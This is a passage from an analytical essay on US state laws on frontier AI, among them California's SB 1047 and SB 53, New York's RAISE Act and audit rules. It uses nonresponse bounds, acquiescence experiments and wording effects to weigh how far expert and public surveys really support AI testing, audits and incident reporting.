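After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help California develop workable rules. Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Its report recommended third-party assessments, among other measures. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which his office described as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

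| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Assess each covered model, and do not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish how the company assesses and addresses catastrophic risk |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Disclose whether an independent third party reviewed the company's work on risk |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
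| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |

SB 53 nearly required audits. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of the bill with annual outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law replaced the audits with the disclosure duty that CalMatters (2025) describes. Experts in the 2023 survey had rated audits and incident reporting almost equally, so their ratings could not have been used to predict that only incident reporting would become law in California. A shortage of auditors may have contributed to the removal of audits as much as opposition to them did.

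The governor signed the narrower bill, SB 53, but it got no more votes in the state Senate than SB 1047 had, passing by 29 to 8. Legislators had been willing to pass a broader bill a year earlier. A law also seems to have been needed to get companies to report incidents. Rishi Bommasani, who helps run a Stanford project on AI transparency, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group had recently studied regularly did so.

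New York followed with the RAISE Act, which sets transparency, safety and reporting requirements for developers of large models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law. California's governor had signed similar requirements into law after vetoing a stronger bill.

Illinois has since gone further on audits with SB 315, of July 2026, which requires independent audits every year. In September 2026, Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates auditors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, anyone who does an AI audit required by state law will first have to enrol with a state agency and describe their methods. This is weaker than the accreditation that experts favoured in the thresholds survey, because enrolment does not prove that an auditor is competent. But the rule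 covers audits of any AI system, so the same register could include both firms that look for bias in hiring programs and firms that check for dangerous capabilities.

The little polling on these later laws comes from campaigners. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, surveyed Congressman Jay Obernolte's California district. Of the respondents, 56% opposed what the group called his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who supported weakening them. "Weaken" is a loaded word, and asking about replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national standard might have produced a very different result. In the poll that Ball helped to write, 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI, while 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing.

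## How much of the agreement sampling and wording could explain

Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 78%, largely because pollsters described the bill differently. How the questions were asked, or who answered them, could also explain much of the high support for testing, audits and incident reporting. Simple arithmetic and experiments on survey questions show roughly how large these effects could be.

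### The surveys side by side

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports the survey with the most detail on separate harms. In August 2024, specialists in five fields, including AI safety and discrimination, rated 27 measures on whether each would reduce four harms: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats such as biological weapons, and discrimination. They were asked to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. According to the paper, a high rating is not an endorsement, because an expert may expect a measure to work and still think it costs too much.

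The table compares this survey with others that covered similar measures. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Survey | Who answered, and how they were chosen | Response rate | Wording | Costs or objections stated | Harms rated separately | Testing | Audits | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty practices, 2023 | AI safety and governance experts, invited | 55% | General | No | No | 98% | 98% | 96% |
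| 27 measures, 2024 | Specialists in five fields, invited | 25% | Short definitions | No | Yes | 70–86% | 62–87% | 70–91% |
| Thresholds, 2024 | OECD network and AI researchers, invited | 44% | General and specific | No | No | – | At least 64% (accredited auditors check for breaches) | – |
| Machine-learning authors, 2019 | Everyone on a conference list | 17% | General | No | No | 59% (review of papers) | – | – |
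| Local officials, 2022–23 | US officials, random sample | – | Specific | No | No | – | 52% (bias in hiring) | – |
| Maryland survey, 2025 | US adults, opt-in panel | 8% | Specific | Yes | No | 79% | 78% | – |
| Verasight, 2026 | US adults, polling sample | – | Fairly general | No | No | 89% (independent review) | – | – |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | US adults, polling sample | – | General | Slower development | No | 86% (safety standards) | – | – |
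| SB 1047 poll with a critic, 2024 | Likely California voters, polling sample | – | Fairly specific | Yes | No | – | 62% (whole bill) | – |

Only the first two surveys have figures for incident reporting, and both relied on invited experts. There is therefore much less evidence that the wider public wants incident reporting than that it wants testing.

Support for audits was 98% in the 2023 survey and between 62% and 87% in the 2024 survey of 27 measures. The 2024 respondents came from more fields and read a fuller definition. They were also asked whether audits would reduce a particular harm, while the 2023 respondents were asked whether companies should commission audits. These figures alone don't show how much each difference affected the results.

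### People who did not answer

Survey reports usually give the views of people who replied, but those who did not may think differently. The economist Charles Manski popularised a cautious alternative: calculating the full range of results that the missing answers could produce. If a share *r* of the people invited reply, and a share *p* of those agree, support among everyone invited must lie between *rp*, if every non-respondent disagrees, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if they all agree.

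In the 2023 survey, support for outside audits among all 92 people invited could be anywhere from 54% (50 people) to 99% (91 people), depending on how those who didn't respond would have answered. In the survey of 27 measures, the lowest of the four ratings for audits was 62%, or about 47 of 76 people. Among all 303 people approached for that survey, support could therefore be anywhere from 16% (47 people) to 90% (274 people).

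The true level of support is unlikely to be near either end of the range, because people ignore surveys for many reasons that have little to do with audits. Schuett and colleagues sent extra reminders in case email filters had caught their invitations. The 2024 team suspected that summer holidays and a long questionnaire had put people off. In that survey, 29 people started but did not finish. Support would be as low as 16% only if all 29 rejected audits, along with everyone who never opened the survey.

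The 2024 team also published the fields and sectors of the people it approached, which gives some idea of who did not reply. The response rate was about 27% among both bias specialists and AI safety specialists, so nonresponse did not tilt the sample towards safety. Only about 12% of the people from industry replied. If the rest did not reply because they disliked regulation, the published figures overstate support.

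A less extreme assumption is that non-respondents were half as likely to agree as respondents. Support among everyone invited would then be 76% for audits in 2023 and 39% for the lowest-rated measure in 2024. For a majority of the 303 people invited in 2024 to support that measure, about 46% of non-respondents would have had to agree. This is quite plausible, but the survey alone can't establish it.

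These ranges apply only to people on the invitation list. If half the people on a better 2023 list had been AI ethics scholars, and the other half had agreed at the observed rate of 98%, total support could have been anywhere from 49% to 99%, depending on how the scholars answered. A higher response rate would not have narrowed this range, because the team did not invite those scholars.

### Fourteen bias specialists

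The survey of 27 measures included only 14 specialists in discrimination among its 76 respondents. Its main results combine everyone's ratings, so they show little about a group this small. About 29 respondents did not agree that audits would reduce the lowest-rated harm, and all 14 specialists could have been among them. For incident reporting, the highest rating was 91%, which means about seven respondents did not agree. At least seven of the specialists must therefore have agreed, but the specialists could still have been evenly divided.

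Separate figures for the 14 would still be imprecise. Suppose that 10 of them, or 71%, thought that audits would reduce discrimination. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the wider group, and it works better for small samples than the usual margin of error:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share who agree, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 10 of 14 agreeing, the interval runs from about 45% to 88%, so the share of bias specialists who support the claim could be slightly under half or well over half. If all 14 agreed, the interval would still run from 78% to 100%.

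A comparison between fields would be even less certain. If 26 of the 29 safety specialists (90%) agreed, their level of agreement would be 18 points higher than that of the bias specialists in this example. By the same method, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 5 points higher among bias specialists to 45 points higher among safety specialists. The survey could therefore miss a large disagreement between the two fields. The calculation also treats the 14 bias specialists as a random sample, but the team chose whom to approach, partly through recommendations and professional networks, so the real uncertainty is greater.

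### People who agree with anything

Acquiescence, or agreeing out of habit, is easier to measure. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) describes the usual experiment. Researchers randomly split a sample in half and show each half one of two opposite statements, such as "individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions" and the reverse. If nobody agrees out of habit, the share who agree with the first statement should match the share who disagree with the second.

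Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated an experiment of this kind using true and false claims about American elections. On an online panel with many careless or dishonest respondents, the average gap between the two versions was about 12 points, compared with about 15 in the original experiment on the same panel. On a better panel, the gap was about 5 points.

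YouGov asked a random group of people in Britain whether they agreed or disagreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, and 24% agreed. It asked another random group to choose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", and 17% chose "too little". Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may explain less than the full 7-point gap, since the second question also offered a moderate answer.

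A simple model shows how much effects of this size could change measured support for audits. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agree with any statement, and the rest answer sincerely, with a share *s* of them agreeing. Total agreement is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, and the gap in measured support between opposite wordings is *a*. If *a* is 15% and total agreement is 80%, then 76% of the sincere respondents agree. If the sincere respondents were evenly divided, *a* would have to be 60% to produce total agreement of 80%, which is four times the largest average gap in these experiments. For total agreement of 98%, *a* would have to be 96%.

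Acquiescence alone is very unlikely to produce agreement of 80% or more, but it could matter for figures closer to 50%. If 15% of respondents agreed regardless of what they were asked, the 59% support for pre-publication review among machine-learning authors would fall to 52% among the rest.

These experiments used members of the public, and most of the questions were about facts, so the size of the effect among AI experts is uncertain. The gap can also be much larger than average on some questions. Cruz and colleagues found a gap of nearly 25 points on a rumour about immigrants eating pets, among people on the lower-quality panel who claimed a postgraduate degree. But several public polls on AI avoided the problem by asking people to choose between two priorities, and 73% to 80% still chose caution over speed or staying ahead.

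### One-sided reasons and missing costs

Other features of wording can have larger effects. YouGov asked three random groups about British membership of the European Convention on Human Rights. In the group asked a neutral question, 20% wanted to leave and 48% wanted to stay. In the second group, 38% agreed with a statement that leaving would give Britain better control of its borders. In the third, 61% agreed with a statement that staying would protect everyone's rights. The one-sided statements raised support for leaving by 18 points and for staying by 13, although part of each increase probably came from the agree/disagree format.

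The polls on SB 1047 show a similar effect. Compared with the wording that a critic helped write, a co-sponsor's one-sided description of the bill produced 16 points more support, and the Chamber of Commerce's produced 34 points less.

Mentioning a serious downside can affect answers even more. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 experiment in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties".

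A fall of 25 points would reduce the 89% support for independent review in the Verasight poll to 64%, still a clear majority. But there is no good reason to expect the same fall for AI. Gallup and Quinnipiac tested support only mildly by mentioning slower development, which many people wanted anyway. A harder test would mention a drawback that nearly everyone dislikes, such as a two-year delay to a new medical tool or a large rise in price.

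### What these effects leave unexplained

Acquiescence cannot explain one result in the survey of 27 measures. Respondents chose the ten measures that they thought would work best together, so including one measure meant leaving out another. The average measure therefore appeared in 37% (10/27) of the lists. Almost two-thirds of respondents included outside audits, which suggests a real preference for them among the people who took part. The paper also highlights seven other measures, partly because more than 40% of respondents chose them, but 40% is barely above the average.

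The separate ratings give some support to the idea that one measure can reduce several harms. For audits, the four ratings ranged from 62% to 87%, so at least 49% of respondents must have thought that audits would reduce both the highest- and lowest-rated harms (62 + 87 − 100 = 49). The equivalent minimum for incident reporting is 61%. In written comments, though, some experts doubted that auditors could easily detect bias or risks that develop slowly.

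The measures also ranked in a fairly similar order in the two expert surveys. Risk assessment and outside audits had very strong support in both, while checks on customers' identities had less. Random or careless answers would not produce a consistent order, but the percentages could still be inaccurate. In a Pew Research Center experiment on bad experiences such as losing a job, asking about each one separately instead of in a checklist raised the figures by 8 points on average but hardly changed their order. The 2024 team also used the 2023 survey as a source for its list of measures, so some of the similarity in order may come from shared descriptions.

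The ranking also depends on which measures the researchers include. None of the fifty statements in 2023 covered whistleblower protection, which one respondent suggested adding. The 2024 team included it, and it was among the most popular measures in both the ratings and the lists of ten.

None of the surveys in the table found a majority against testing, audits or incident reporting, even when respondents had read objections. Respondents did reject other ideas, as local officials did with a universal basic income. Only an unusually strong bias could turn widespread opposition to testing into the majorities in favor that several differently worded surveys found.

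Agreement weakens when a proposal specifies who decides, as in the thresholds survey, or lets the government block a risky system, as in the Verasight poll. The 98% in the 2023 survey is therefore a poor estimate of support for an audit that could stop a release. The evidence of majority support for some kind of outside scrutiny is much stronger, except among AI ethics scholars and ordinary company staff, whom researchers have hardly surveyed.

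### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would draw separate random samples of AI safety authors, AI ethics authors and company staff. Researchers could compile the two author lists from conference papers and treat people who publish in both fields as a separate group. Company staff are harder to reach because no public list of them exists. The companies could select employees at random from their payrolls and forward them an anonymous questionnaire from a university, so that managers would not see the answers.

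Each person would rate one of two versions of the same measure, assigned at random:

- **General:** the 2023 statement on outside audits, word for word.
- **Specific:** an accredited firm must test each powerful model for discrimination and dangerous capabilities and publish its findings, and the company may not release the model or its weights if it fails.

Putting the 2023 statement to a random sample would show how far support falls short of the original 98%, though events since then could explain some of the difference. Both versions should use the 2023 agree/disagree scale so that the results can be compared with the original. Saris and colleagues found that this format gives less reliable answers than options written for each question, such as "require by law" or "leave to companies". But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, should raise agreement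 with both versions by similar amounts and so have little effect on the difference between them.

Respondents would then rank eight measures, including some that ethics scholars have asked for, such as disclosure of training data. Next, they would explain in their own words why they supported or opposed the audit, rather than choose from a list of reasons, which can suggest answers. Pew Research Center found that after the 2008 US election, 58% of voters chose the economy from a list when asked what had decided their vote, but only 35% named it without a list. Respondents would rate how well the audit would reduce discrimination and the risk of catastrophe last, so that these two questions could not influence the reasons they gave.

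Each explanation predicts a different set of results.

| | The audit reduces both harms | People agree for different reasons | Wording or sampling produced the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific version | Support stays high in both communities | Support falls mainly in the community whose reasons conflict with a detail | Support falls by similar amounts in both, or was already low for the general version |
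| Ranking | High in both | High in both, or in only one | Low in at least one |
| Reasons | Many people mention both harms | Each community mainly mentions its own concern | Many answers are vague or blank |
| Ratings for each harm | High for both | High for a person's own concern, lower for the other | Little relation to support for the audit |

The study would need many more respondents than the expert surveys had. Suppose 85% of both communities support the general version, and the specific version leaves support unchanged among safety authors but reduces it to 70% among ethics authors. Researchers would need about 210 people for each version in each community to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Adding company staff as a third group would bring the total to about 1,260 respondents. At the 17% response rate of the 2019 survey, the team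 would have to invite about 7,400 people.

If support for the specific version fell in both communities, the cause could still be unclear. Respondents might have understood "audit" differently before they read the details, or they might object to letting an auditor block a release. Researchers could follow up by varying one detail at a time, starting with the power to block a release, and asking the people who changed sides why.
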